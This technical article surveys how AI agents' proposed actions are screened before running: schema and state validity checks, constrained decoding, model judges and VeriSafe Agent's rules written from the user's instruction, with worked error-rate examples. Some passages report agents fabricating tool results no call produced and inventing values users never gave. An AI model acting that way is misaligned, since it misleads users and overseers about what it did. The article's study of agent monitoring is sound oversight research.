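# Screening AI agent actions before they run: rule-based validity checks and model-based judges

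## The two questions asked of an agent's next action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. A GUI agent reads the screen of a phone or computer and then clicks, types or scrolls through the graphical user interface. A tool-calling agent writes shell commands, edits files or sends requests to other programs. Each step an agent proposes, such as one click or one tool call with its arguments, is an action. Screening an action means testing it, ideally before it runs, and holding it back if it fails. The test can be a validity check, which applies a fixed rule to determine whether the action is well formed and whether the software can execute it in the current state. It can also be a judge, often called a critic, which is a second model that assesses whether the action advances the user's task.

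*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking each action before it runs: errors accumulate over long tasks, and some actions have irreversible consequences. If an agent gets nine actions in ten right and any single mistake ruins the task, it completes a ten-step task about 35 percent of the time and a thirty-step task about 4 percent of the time. Real agents do better than this because many mistakes are easy to undo. For example, an agent that opens the wrong page can usually press the back button. Payments and sent messages are the standard examples of irreversible actions.

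### The agent loop, and where a check fits in it

An agent repeatedly observes the current state and proposes an action, which the software executes, and then observes the result. Each proposal depends on the user's goal, the earlier steps and the latest observation. For a GUI agent, the observation is mostly a screenshot, sometimes with a list of the buttons and text fields on it. For a tool-calling agent, it is text, such as a command's output, an error message or the contents of a file. Neither kind of observation shows the whole state of the system.

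*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the actions open to an agent on one screen of a coffee shop's app. They include buttons for medium, large and extra-large cups, plus and minus buttons for the number of cups, a button that adds the drink to the cart, and scrolling in four directions. Suppose a user has asked for one large coffee and the app starts on medium. The agent should propose a click on the large cup, the software taps that spot, and the next screenshot should show the large cup selected. A tool-calling agent with direct access to the shop's ordering system would instead propose a call that names the drink, size and quantity, and would get back a confirmation or an error.

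A check before execution can use the goal, the history, the current screen and the proposed action. Because the action hasn't run yet, rejecting it only means the agent has to try again. But a judge at this stage must predict what the action will do, which Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, consider at least as hard as choosing the action.

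A check that runs after the action can also use the new screen, and comparing two screenshots is easier than predicting one. BacktrackAgent executes the action, runs a rule and a judge on the pages before and after, and tries a different action if either check fails. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) likewise recommends checking the real outcome by default. This works when the mistake can still be corrected, such as a wrong cup size, but not once the agent has paid for the wrong drink. For that reason, Lee and colleagues argue that a real safeguard has to act before the action runs.

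A late check that waits for an error message can also miss failures that don't produce one. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures, in which the system refuses the action and the agent can try again, from silent failures, in which the action affects the wrong target and nothing signals a problem. For example, an agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file after the file has shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines but reports success, so a repair process that starts only after a visible failure would not run.

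Some systems look for a middle way and check a predicted or simulated result. The techniques differ a good deal:

- Qian can score several candidate actions on rough layouts of the next screen, provided that a separate model is available to predict them.
- Lee and colleagues have app developers add a few lines of code that report which change a tap would cause, before the tap goes through.
- For recorded data on which nobody can run the wrong action, the BacktrackAgent team draws a red box around the button in the old screenshot. This shows where the click would land but not what would follow.

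An agent can also combine checks at several points. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGUI*, built an agent that checks after planning, before each step and after each action. The earlier agents in their comparison, including Mobile-Agent, AssistGUI and Agent S, check only after the action. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, a 2025 paper on software testing, describes a simpler pair of checks. A readiness check tests whether the screen contains the elements that the next action needs, and a separate observation after the action tests whether the screen changed.

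### Can it run, does it help, is it allowed?

Back on the coffee screen, the agent might propose any of four actions.

- **A malformed click.** The agent names the large cup but gives only one corner of the button's position where the format requires two. A validity check should catch this by trying to parse the action.
- **A click on a missing button.** The action has the right format but names a small cup, and the screen offers none. A validity check should catch this too, by comparing the name with the list of elements on the screen.
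- **A valid click on the wrong size.** The agent picks the extra-large cup. The button exists, the tap works and the app responds. A validity check has no grounds for complaint, so a judge has to catch it by comparing the action with what the user asked for.
- **The right click.** The agent picks the large cup. Both checks should let it through, and a check that stops it has made an error of its own.

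The middle two are not always distinct. If the software ignores the button's name and taps the coordinates, the click on the missing "small cup" button will land on whatever is there, perhaps the medium cup, and the agent will order the wrong size. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which an agent announced a click on a "Sales" menu but gave coordinates for the "Catalog" icon next to it. An older judge, GUI-Critic-R1, relied on the announcement and approved the click. The paper's own judge received a screenshot with a marker at the exact coordinates and rejected it. A format rule would not have caught the error, because the click was executable.

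Whether an action helps also depends on when the agent takes it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows its plan and clicks a drop-down menu that is already open. The click closes the menu, though it would have been correct a moment earlier.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that grade computer-using agents, has a usable definition of "advancing the task". A step is correct if it raises the chance that the task succeeds, incorrect if it lowers that chance, and redundant if it leaves the chance unchanged. Choosing the large cup is correct, while choosing the extra-large cup is incorrect because the agent then has to fix the mistake. Scrolling down and back up again is redundant because it only takes time. The benchmark largely leaves out redundant steps because they do less harm and annotators found them hard to identify reliably. The definition also allows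 several correct actions on one screen. For example, an agent can find a drink through the search box or by browsing the menu. For OS-Oracle's benchmark, human experts labeled each action so that a sensible step would not count as wrong merely because it differed from a recorded solution.

Neither test determines whether the agent has permission to act or whether the action is safe. Suppose the app offers a saved card that belongs to the user's employer. The payment button works, and pressing it completes the order, but the user never agreed to use that card. Althoubi explicitly assumes a mistaken agent rather than a malicious one, and says the paper's rules do not cover valid commands with harmful effects.

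Permission still comes up constantly in work on screening because it needs the same mechanism, one that intercepts an action, inspects it, and releases or stops it. *Coati* (2026), a system for running agents on Android phones, runs safety checks on the device after it identifies the element an action targets and before it executes the tap. A small model then compares the screens before and after the tap with the expected outcome. Lee and colleagues hold back the app's own code for a button until their check passes, and the same check stops both a wrong restaurant booking and an unwanted payment.

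This overlap makes the papers' headline figures harder to compare than they appear. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a judge that gives a single yes or no on whether a step is feasible and likely to make progress, so a "no" could mean that a button is missing or that a size is wrong. *CUARewardBench* counts a task as failed if the agent causes harmful side effects, so its definition of a correct step partly covers safety. BacktrackAgent's rule-based check requires the page to change after the action, so it can't be applied to the proposed action alone.

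### Counting a check's errors

A flag is a check's verdict that an action is wrong. Its usefulness depends partly on the base error rate, which is how often the agent errs. For *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in a set of recorded agent runs, and about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps were wrong. They had picked tasks whose outcome was hard to judge, so the figure is not an average for agents in general. The example below uses this one-in-ten rate with invented counts.

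| | Wrong actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Let through | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The measures follow from the table:

- The **base error rate** is the share of proposed actions that are wrong before any screening: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
- **Recall** is the share of wrong actions that the check flags: 60 of 100, or 60 percent. The **miss rate** is the rest, 40 percent.
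- **Precision** is the share of flagged actions that really are wrong: 60 of 105, or 57 percent.
- The **false block rate** is the share of good actions that the check stops: 45 of 900, or 5 percent.

**Coverage** is the range of error types a check can detect. A format rule can have perfect recall on malformed clicks and still never flag a wrong cup size, however carefully its designers tune it.

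Of the 895 actions this check lets through, 40 are wrong, or about 4.5 percent. If the agent tries again after every rejection, with the same odds each time, the ten-step task from the start of the section would succeed about 63 percent of the time instead of 35. But the check also blocks good actions. With a false block rate of 5 percent, the chance of at least one needless rejection over ten good actions is 40 percent.

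Accuracy alone doesn't show most of this. The check is right on 915 of 1,000 actions, but a check that never flags anything would be right on 900. Wan and colleagues therefore report F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Even with a recording of the whole run, their own judge, SeekJudge-9B, reached a precision of 44.5 percent and a recall of 33.1 percent on wrong steps.

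Precision also belongs to the pairing of check and agent, and not to the check alone. With base error rate b, recall R and false block rate F,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

If the same check screens a better agent that errs only 2 percent of the time, precision falls from 57 to about 20 percent, so about four in five flags are false alarms.

Papers use the word "positive" in opposite senses. For Lee and colleagues a positive is a detected error, and for Althoubi a false positive is a valid command that the check refuses. In *CUARewardBench* a positive is a success, so a false positive is a wrong action that was approved, and precision is the share of approved actions that are correct. By that convention the check in the table has a precision of 96 percent (855 of 895) instead of 57 percent. The OS-Oracle team also calls correct actions positive. BacktrackAgent's paper uses both senses,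 since its training data lists correct actions as positive but its results give precision and recall for wrong ones.

*CUARewardBench* uses the term "negative predictive value" for what is defined above as precision. Its best method, which combines the votes of several vision-language models and prompts, reaches a precision of 85.1 percent on single steps. But the benchmark contains 182 good and 164 bad steps, a base error rate of 47 percent. At that error rate, the check in the table would have a precision of 92 percent.

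## Rule-based validity checks on tool calls and screen actions

A validity check on a tool call compares the model's output with the tool's schema, a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name and arguments, marks which arguments are required, and sets the type and range of each value. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, counts a call as invalid if it omits a required parameter, uses a wrong type, combines incompatible parameters or names a tool that isn't on the list of available tools. The tests run in a fixed order because software can't test an argument's type until it has identified the tool.

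```
check_call(output, tools, state):
    call = parse(output)
    if call is unreadable:               reject "not a readable call"
    if call.tool not in tools:           reject "unknown tool"
    schema = tools[call.tool]
    if any argument not in schema:       reject "unknown argument"
    if any required argument missing:    reject "missing argument"
    for each argument:
        if type does not match:          reject "wrong type"
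        if value is out of range:        reject "value not allowed"
    for each precondition of the call:
        if state shows it is false:      reject "cannot run now"
    pass
```

Suppose the coffee shop's ordering system offers a tool named `add_to_cart` with three required arguments: a drink, a size (medium, large or extra-large) and a quantity, which must be a whole number from 1 to 20. The user wants one large coffee, and the model proposes this call:

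```
{"tool": "add_to_cart",
 "arguments": {"drink": "coffee", "size": "extra-large", "quantity": "1"}}
```

The output parses, the tool exists, and all three arguments are known and present. The type test fails because the quotation marks turn the quantity into text. The agent removes them and tries again. Every value now has the right type and range, and the shop has coffee in stock, so the call passes and the user gets the wrong size. The checks caught the harmless type error but missed the wrong size. Catching that takes a judge or a rule written from the user's own instruction.

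Two teams could report quite different rates of invalid calls from the same outputs, depending on how strictly they parse and check them. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark for language models with under two billion parameters, uses a lenient parser that strips formatting marks and reads everything between the first opening brace and the last closing one. It also reports a strict score, which requires the whole response to be valid JSON, the text format most tool calls use. Its basic success measure allows extra arguments, but a second measure does not.

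*Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures what a schema validator adds to a complete system. The system splits a long list of candidate tools into up to six groups and has the model propose a call from each. A validator then checks the tool name, argument names, required arguments and types, but not whether values are in range. The model then chooses again from only the tools whose calls passed.

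On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark of tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 53.54 percent alone and 64.77 percent with the full system, with 20 candidate tools per question. Removing the validator lowered the system's score by 12.5 points to 52.24 percent, slightly below the model alone. However, the validator narrows the list of tools here and doesn't check the final call, so the result doesn't show how many bad calls it would stop if it checked them just before execution.

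### Whether a call can run in the current state

A call can satisfy its schema and still be impossible to execute, for example because it names a file that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in coding agents. It intercepts each proposed command, extracts the conditions the command depends on, and tests them against the live workspace with read-only lookups. If an agent proposes to run `reproduce.py` in a certain folder, the system checks whether the file exists there and reports a mismatch if it doesn't. Other conditions include whether a Python module defines the name that a script imports, whether a requested test exists, and whether a line number falls inside the open file.

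The team tested it on 2,508 labeled actions from failed runs of four coding agents. It flagged 1,011 of 1,401 invalid actions and 64 of 1,107 others, for a recall of 72 percent, a precision of 94 percent and a false block rate of about 6 percent. This performance depended on both inspecting the workspace and testing the extracted conditions. A simpler version, a code linter that never looked at the workspace, had a recall of 2.5 percent. Another, which flagged every extracted condition without testing it, had a recall of 98 percent but a precision of 58 percent.

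Three language models, Qwen3.7 Plus, Codex 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, did worse than the rules when judging the same question. Their recall was 45 to 54 percent and their precision was 64 to 77 percent. Their median times were 14.5 to 17.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the rules. But the models read a condensed description of the workspace, while the rules could look up its state directly, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in access.

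The 94 percent precision also depends on the test's base error rate of 56 percent. In a larger set of agent runs, the same team found that 7.9 percent of calls were invalid. At that rate, the formula in the previous section gives a precision of about 52 percent. This estimate is probably too low, because the valid actions in the test were found by searching for signs of failure and were harder to recognize as valid than ordinary ones.

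### Screen actions

Checking a screen action requires the screen's dimensions and, ideally, an interface tree, which developers often call the accessibility tree. The tree lists the elements that an app or web page exposes to other software, with each element's type, position and state.

```
check_screen_action(action, screen, tree):
    if action.type not in allowed_types:          reject
    if coordinates lie outside the screen:        reject
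    if a named target is missing or disabled:     reject
    if action types text and the intended field
       does not have focus:                       reject
    pass
```

The allowed action types differ between agents. According to *GUITester* (2026), UI-TARS has a scroll action and an action that opens an app, while GUI-Owl has neither and swipes instead of scrolling. A scroll command valid for UI-TARS is therefore malformed for GUI-Owl.

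The focus test matters because typed text goes to whichever field is active. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) lists an error type in which an agent means to type into the right field but an earlier click missed it. A rule that checks only whether some field has focus would let this error through. Some actions also require the app to be in a particular mode. *DocOS* (2026) describes agents that try to change a document before entering edit mode, which a rule can catch if the app exposes its current mode.

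The coordinate test misses most misplaced clicks, because they still land on the screen. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials science software, reports that about 30 percent of the inspected GUI runs by the model Doubao-seed-1-8 contained at least one click on the wrong element. The agent recovered in only half of those runs. In one run, it was supposed to compare two spectra, but it misclicked toolbar icons and opened 19 separate data grids before running out of steps. Each of those clicks was executable. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports frequent coordinate errors by a more recent model, Minimax M3.

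A stronger rule tests whether the coordinates fall inside the element the agent named. This would catch the earlier "Sales" click that landed on "Catalog", if the tree lists both with correct positions. It wouldn't help when the agent names the wrong element and clicks it accurately.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* sorts GUI agents' mistakes into 11 types. These rules can't catch several of them, such as choosing the wrong button, editing the wrong file or skipping a necessary save. A rule is more likely to catch unsupported keyboard shortcuts. Another type is actions that change nothing, which a rule can usually detect only after they run.

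### Constrained decoding

The checks described so far reject a malformed call after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and uses those probabilities to draw the next token.

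As Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, explain, the software works out before each draw which tokens could continue a text that fits the schema, and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. If A is the set of allowed tokens and z(i) the score of token i, then with ordinary sampling each allowed token has the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all j in A,

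and every other token has probability zero. Their software lets the model write freely until it opens a tool call, then switches to the rules for that particular tool.

In the coffee example, the model can only choose medium, large or extra-large for the size argument. It can't write "small", and it can't put quotation marks around the quantity. But it can still choose extra-large, because the schema doesn't depend on what the user asked for. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives real cases from BFCL, using the model Dream-Instruct. All outputs satisfied the schema, but some contained a permitted value that was wrong, or left out an optional argument that the model could have inferred.

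Li and colleagues measured both the format and the correctness of calls on a later version of BFCL:

| Model | Valid format, unconstrained | Valid format, constrained | Correct call, unconstrained | Correct call, constrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.07% | 100% | 6.07% | 32.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.70% | 100% | 33.12% | 77.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.95% | 100% | 59.48% | 80.93% |
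| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.94% | 100% | 45.60% | 86.41% |

These gains are large, and they come mostly from calls that would have been right but for their format. However, if both measures cover the same set of calls, the share of well-formed but wrong calls also rose, from about 6 to 14 percent for the 70B model and from about 7 to 19 percent for the 8B model. Some errors that a validity check would have flagged became errors that it can't detect. For example, a model that would otherwise have written "small" has to pick one of the three available sizes, and the call will then pass the check.

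Restricting which tool names a model can output can raise or lower its accuracy. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) allowed only the names of the listed tools and options such as "none". On one benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 49.5 to 78.1 percent. But on a test that includes requests for which no tool is suitable, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 83.6 to 60.9 percent, probably because the restriction made it more likely to call a tool.

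Constrained decoding can prevent a wrong choice if the schema excludes it. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and a single tool that runs tests. On 22 of them, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A strict mode that enforces the schema reduced this to zero, because the only valid tool name was also the right one. The number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61.

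The technique also has practical limits. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing the full schema gives better results than enforcing JSON alone, but its conversion script couldn't turn some schemas into a working grammar. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a conflict that arises when the grammar for the final answer also applies while the agent is still working. The model can't call tools if that grammar omits the marker that opens a tool call.

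### How tool-call failures divide

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) separates malformed calls from calls that run with wrong values and from results the agent made up. The experiment used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and seven models including GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each model did a task twice, and in one run the software replaced an argument in the first tool call with a wrong value that still fit the schema, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent with the replacement.

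In 286 pairs, the agent succeeded without the change and failed with it. Those failures divide as follows:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong parameters: the right tool ran, but never with the right argument | 157 | 55% |
| Incomplete: a required call never ran | 48 | 17% |
| Refused | 39 | 14% |
| Fabricated: the agent reported a result or change that no call produced | 27 | 9% |
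| Wrong values in the answer despite correct calls | 9 | 3% |
| Schema errors: every call failed validation | 6 | 2% |

The shares measure what follows from one wrong but valid argument, not how often each failure occurs naturally. In 152 of the 157 runs with wrong parameters, the agent's own arguments had been correct. Still, the shares show that a schema check can do little here. Gurram also tested a monitor that steps in after a second validation or tool error. It fired on 3.2 percent of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5 percent of runs of the same tasks without one, so it didn't distinguish between them. Its running time was negligible, at a median of 7 microseconds per run.

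Rule-based checks often can't catch fabrication, where an agent reports a tool result it never obtained, because there is no call to check. Across 13 models, the share of runs with fabricated results ranged from zero (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5 percent (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B). Much of this came from the surrounding software, which accepted an action and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run without executing the action. The software could reject any final answer that follows an unexecuted action.

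*Agent Seer* (2026) generates test scenarios from tool specifications and examines the errors agents make without any interference. It classified 360 argument failures by their main fault. Inaccurate values accounted for 62 percent and irrelevant arguments for 12 percent. The remaining 26 percent were problems of format, type, completeness or naming, most of which a detailed schema could catch.

The proportion of argument errors that involve missing or extra parameters varies by model. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), these errors made up 48 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's argument errors, but about 83 percent of those made by Hammer2.1-7B, a model specialized in tool calls. A schema check would therefore catch a much larger share of Hammer2.1-7B's argument errors, as long as the schema marks the missing arguments as required.

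Shan and colleagues provide the largest count of invalid calls. They examined 120,801 calls by the coding agent SWE-agent and confirmed 9,595, or 7.9 percent, as invalid. The rate was 8.2 percent in failed runs and 6.2 percent in successful ones. Only about 1 percent of all calls broke a tool's schema. Most of the other invalid calls referred to files, modules or functions that didn't exist, so a check that reads the schema but not the workspace would have missed them.

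*You Know What I Mean* (2026) reports error rates for newer models, but for final answers rather than tool calls. Agents could make up to ten tool calls to find the GitHub page that a conversation referred to. Six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave a malformed link in 0.2 to 3.8 percent of runs and a link to a nonexistent page in 1.0 to 6.5 percent. They linked to a real but wrong page in 26 to 42 percent. If tool calls follow a similar pattern, validity rules can catch only a small and shrinking share of current models' errors.

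### Where the rules misfire

A fixed rule always gives the same result on the same input, but the input can be wrong. An interface tree may lag behind the screen and still list a button that has disappeared, or not yet list one that has just loaded. Some apps, often maps, games and remote desktops, draw their contents as a picture and provide no separate entry for each element. A rule that rejects every target missing from the tree would repeatedly block valid clicks in such apps.

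The solution is to distinguish "false" from "unknown". StateMirror rejects a command only if a lookup confirms that a condition is false, and allows it if the lookup is inconclusive. This keeps false alarms low but misses more invalid commands. Similarly, a check for a GUI agent should reject a click on a button that the tree lists as disabled, but not a click on an element missing from the tree. A screenshot-based judge can then examine clicks on missing elements.

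A page can also change between the check and the click, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose a banner loads at the top of the coffee menu and pushes everything down by one row. The click's coordinates are still on the screen, but they now point to the medium cup instead of the large one. Tying the click to the element instead of the coordinates helps, and so does repeating the check immediately before the click. Repeating the check matters most when a slow judge runs between the first check and the click, because the first result can then be 15 seconds old.

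A check can also go wrong when the command itself changes the state. For example, a single command may create a script and then run it, but the script doesn't exist yet at the time of the check. Shan and colleagues name files created during execution as a main source of StateMirror's 64 false alarms, along with text that only looks like a file path. In 288 of its 390 misses, the software failed to extract the relevant condition from the command or to reconstruct the file involved, so it never made the right check.

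Schemas can be too loose or too strict. If the coffee shop's schema sets no upper limit on the quantity, an order for 1,000 cups will pass. A stricter schema can backfire because a model may invent a value for a required argument. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing information instead of asking the user. If a schema requires a delivery address, the model could then supply a well-formed one that nobody gave.

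Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, studied tool calls that are rejected only because of their form. They rewrote the same set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways, for example by merging many tools into one with an extra argument for the operation. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77 percent with the original tools to 36 percent with the merged ones. Qwen3 models often kept using the old tool names, and the software rejected these calls even though it could have translated them into the right action.

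Executing such calls instead of rejecting them eliminated much of the loss for some older models. The two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B made almost no errors of this type, so an overly strict schema is mainly a problem with older models. Translating a recognizable call is often better than blocking it.

The most damaging failure may occur in the first line of the pseudocode, where the model's output is parsed. Wang and Sang served Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a parser built for a different tool-call wrapper from the one the model used. The server returned an empty list of calls and no error, which looked the same as the model making no calls. The model scored 0.00 on a set of simple BFCL tasks, compared with 0.96 using the same weights and a matching parser and prompt template. Replacing only the parser or only the template recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196.

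In effect, the mismatched parser blocked every valid call without flagging anything. Developers can detect this by storing the model's raw output next to the parsed calls, and by running a few known-good calls through the whole system before trusting a count of zero.

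## Rules written from the user's instruction

A schema is the same for every customer, so it can't rule out an extra-large drink when a customer asked for a large. A rule written from that customer's instruction can, by letting the agent add a drink to the cart only if the size is large and the quantity is 1. Nobody can write such rules in advance, because every instruction needs its own.

VeriSafe Agent, which Lee and colleagues built at KAIST in South Korea, uses a language model to write the rules. At the start of a task, the model translates the user's instruction into logical conditions. Code inside the app then intercepts each of the agent's taps and reports what the tap would change, and a rule engine checks that change against the conditions before the tap goes through. The app works out the effect itself, so no model has to predict it. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is well behind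 the models of late 2026, for both the translation and the agent.

### Reserving a table before 7 pm

Each rule is a Horn clause, a formula of the form

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o.

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each p is a condition, and o is a step that the agent may take only when all the conditions are true. A condition can concern the state of the app, such as the name of the chosen restaurant, or require that the agent has already taken an earlier step. The notation has no "or", so alternatives need separate rules.

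In the paper's example, a user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 pm, and wants the agent to do nothing if none is available. In simplified notation, the translation is:

```
R1:  restaurant.name = "R"
     ∧ booking.date = today ∧ booking.time < 19:00
     ∧ booking.available = true            → Reserve

R2:  Reserve ∧ result.success = true       → Done

R3:  restaurant.name = "R"
     ∧ booking.date = today ∧ booking.time < 19:00
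     ∧ booking.available ≠ true            → Done
```

Suppose the agent has found R and taps 18:00 today. The app reports the new date and time, so the date and time conditions become true. The app then shows a free table, so the availability condition also becomes true. When the agent proposes to tap the reserve button, every condition of R1 holds, and the engine allows the tap. The app confirms the booking, and R2 marks the task as done.

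Now suppose the agent taps 19:30 instead. The app reports the new time before running the button's code, and the time condition is false. The engine holds the tap back and warns the agent, but allows the same tap if the agent proposes it again. The agent then tries to reserve the table. The engine blocks this tap every time the agent tries it, because R1 fails.

The first check is lenient because a condition is often false only because a step is unfinished. An agent that has to buy three apples may add them one at a time, so the count is wrong until it adds the third. The strict check applies only to actions that the agent marks as critical, those that should complete a step such as Reserve.

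Software fills in the feedback using the rules, so the feedback can include the exact value that is wrong. In a flight-booking example from the conference slides for *VeriSafe Agent* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the message shows the return date the user wanted and the one the agent picked. When the agent is blocked, it gets a list of every unmet condition. Throughout the task, it also receives a roadmap listing the conditions for each step and those it has already met.

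If the app hasn't reported a value yet, any condition on that value counts as false and the action is blocked. StateMirror, the check for coding agents described earlier, instead allows a command when its lookup is inconclusive. Blocking is the safer default for an irreversible action, but one missing report from the app will then stop a correct booking.

### Checking the translation

The model that writes the rules receives the instruction and a list of the states that the app's developers have defined. A program checks the syntax and types of the draft rules. For example, it rejects a condition requiring a restaurant's name to be at least 100, because a name is text. A second model then translates the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the original instruction. If either check finds a fault, the first model gets an explanation and tries again.

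The back-translation matters because a rule can be well formed and still wrong. If the model wrote `time > 19:00`, the types would match, and the engine would reliably block 18:00 and approve 20:00. Translated back, the rule requires a table after 7 pm, and the third model should notice that this doesn't match the user's instruction.

The system can also store rules that worked and use them to guide later translations for the same app. Lee and colleagues call this the warm version and the one without stored rules the cold version.

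### What the evaluation measured

The test set contains 300 instructions for 18 widely used mobile apps. Half come with a recorded run that carries them out correctly. For the other half, the team changed a detail of the instruction so that the same run no longer matched it, for example by asking for newly released books instead of top-selling ones. Each half has 125 mostly simple tasks averaging about 6 steps and 25 hard ones averaging about 19.

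The team compared VeriSafe Agent with two GPT-4o judges, one that reviews each action before it runs and one that reviews it afterward. The overall accuracy and error rates below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall in the March 2025 preprint:

| Check | Accuracy, simple | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, overall | False block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge before the action | 80.4% | 68% | 78.3% | 34% | 9.3% |
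| Judge after the action | 94.8% | 76% | 91.7% | 10% | 6.7% |
| VeriSafe Agent, cold | 95.6% | 88% | 94.3% | 8% | 3.3% |
| VeriSafe Agent, warm | 99.2% | 94% | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The paper gives the warm version's last two figures as its false positive and false negative rates. The warm version flagged 4 of the 150 correct runs and let through 1 of the 150 wrong ones. But it had a stored list of candidate conditions for the instruction it was checking, so the cold version's figures are a better guide to new instructions.

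The paper's headline improvement of 20.4 to 25.6 percent is a relative gain over the judge that runs before the action. VeriSafe Agent is about 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the judge that runs afterward, though that judge can't prevent an irreversible mistake. The gap also depends on how the team ran the judges. On the hard tasks, the judges' F1 scores were 75 and 78 percent in the preprint but 46 and 60 percent in the conference slides, while VeriSafe Agent's scores stayed the same.

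All these rates are for whole runs, which puts a judge that reviews every step at a disadvantage. On the hard tasks, the judge that reviewed actions before they ran flagged 60 percent of the correct runs. If one flag is enough to fail a run, a judge that wrongly rejects just under 5 percent of good steps would flag 60 percent of correct 19-step runs.

The wrong runs also suit a rule-based check because each conflicts with a detail in the instruction, and the conditions record such details. An agent's own mistakes are more varied. For example, it might delete another booking while reserving the right table, and none of the three rules above would stop it.

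In a separate test, the agent attempted the 25 hard tasks and completed 10 without feedback. Of the 15 it had failed, it then completed 9 with the cold version's feedback and 13 with the warm version's. This brought the totals to 19 and 23, which the paper reports as an increase of 90 to 130 percent. With feedback from either judge, the agent completed none of the 15. Part of the gain probably comes from the roadmap rather than screening. In one task, the agent kept switching an upvote on and off until the feedback made clear that the condition was already met.

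### How deterministic the check is

The rule engine is deterministic, but the same instruction doesn't always produce the same rules. Lee and colleagues measured this by repeating the whole process on the 50 hard runs and taking a majority vote. With five repetitions, accuracy rose from 88 to 96 percent for the cold version and from 94 to 100 percent for the warm one, while voting did not improve the judges' accuracy. Most of the rule errors therefore came from chance variation in how the instruction was translated into rules.

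The team notes that an agent usually recovers from a judge's bad advice within one to three actions, whereas a single mistranslated condition could halt the task completely because the rules are deterministic. They accept this risk because they consider a harmful action worse than an occasional needless stop, and they saw no such halt in their tests.

Even the rules in the restaurant example contain questionable choices. They add "today", which the user never said. R3 also lets the agent stop if it finds no table at 18:00, although one may be free at 17:30. A back-translation might not expose either problem, because the third model could interpret the instruction the same way as the first.

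Research on similar translations suggests that such errors are common:

- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Language models identified the individual conditions well but had trouble combining them. In one case, GPT-4o left out an "implies" and built its later formulas on the mistake.
- In *U-Define* (2026), a user required that the cook get a snack during cooking. The model's formula required a snack at some point but dropped the condition about cooking.
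- *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports reversed inequalities and limits on the wrong variable, such as revenue instead of spending.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that models usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. For open-ended tasks, it found no study where the rate of errors in meaning was below 10 percent. VeriSafe Agent's cold version had an overall error rate below that, probably because it can only choose from states that developers have already defined. Newer models also help. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that current models often correctly translate informal goals for video game tests into PDDL, a standard language for automated planning, though subtle errors remain.

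One clear advantage of written rules over a judge's opinion is that people can inspect them. A study of what-if interfaces traced 578 failures to specific parts of the specifications, and a user could similarly spot "today" in a booking rule before the agent starts.

VeriSafe Agent also relies on a model to compare text. Its engine has to treat "Jan 01" and "January 1st" as the same date, so it uses an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to measure how similar two pieces of text are. It treats them as equivalent when their similarity reaches 0.7. The comparison is repeatable, but it's still a learned estimate and could mistake one branch of a restaurant for another.

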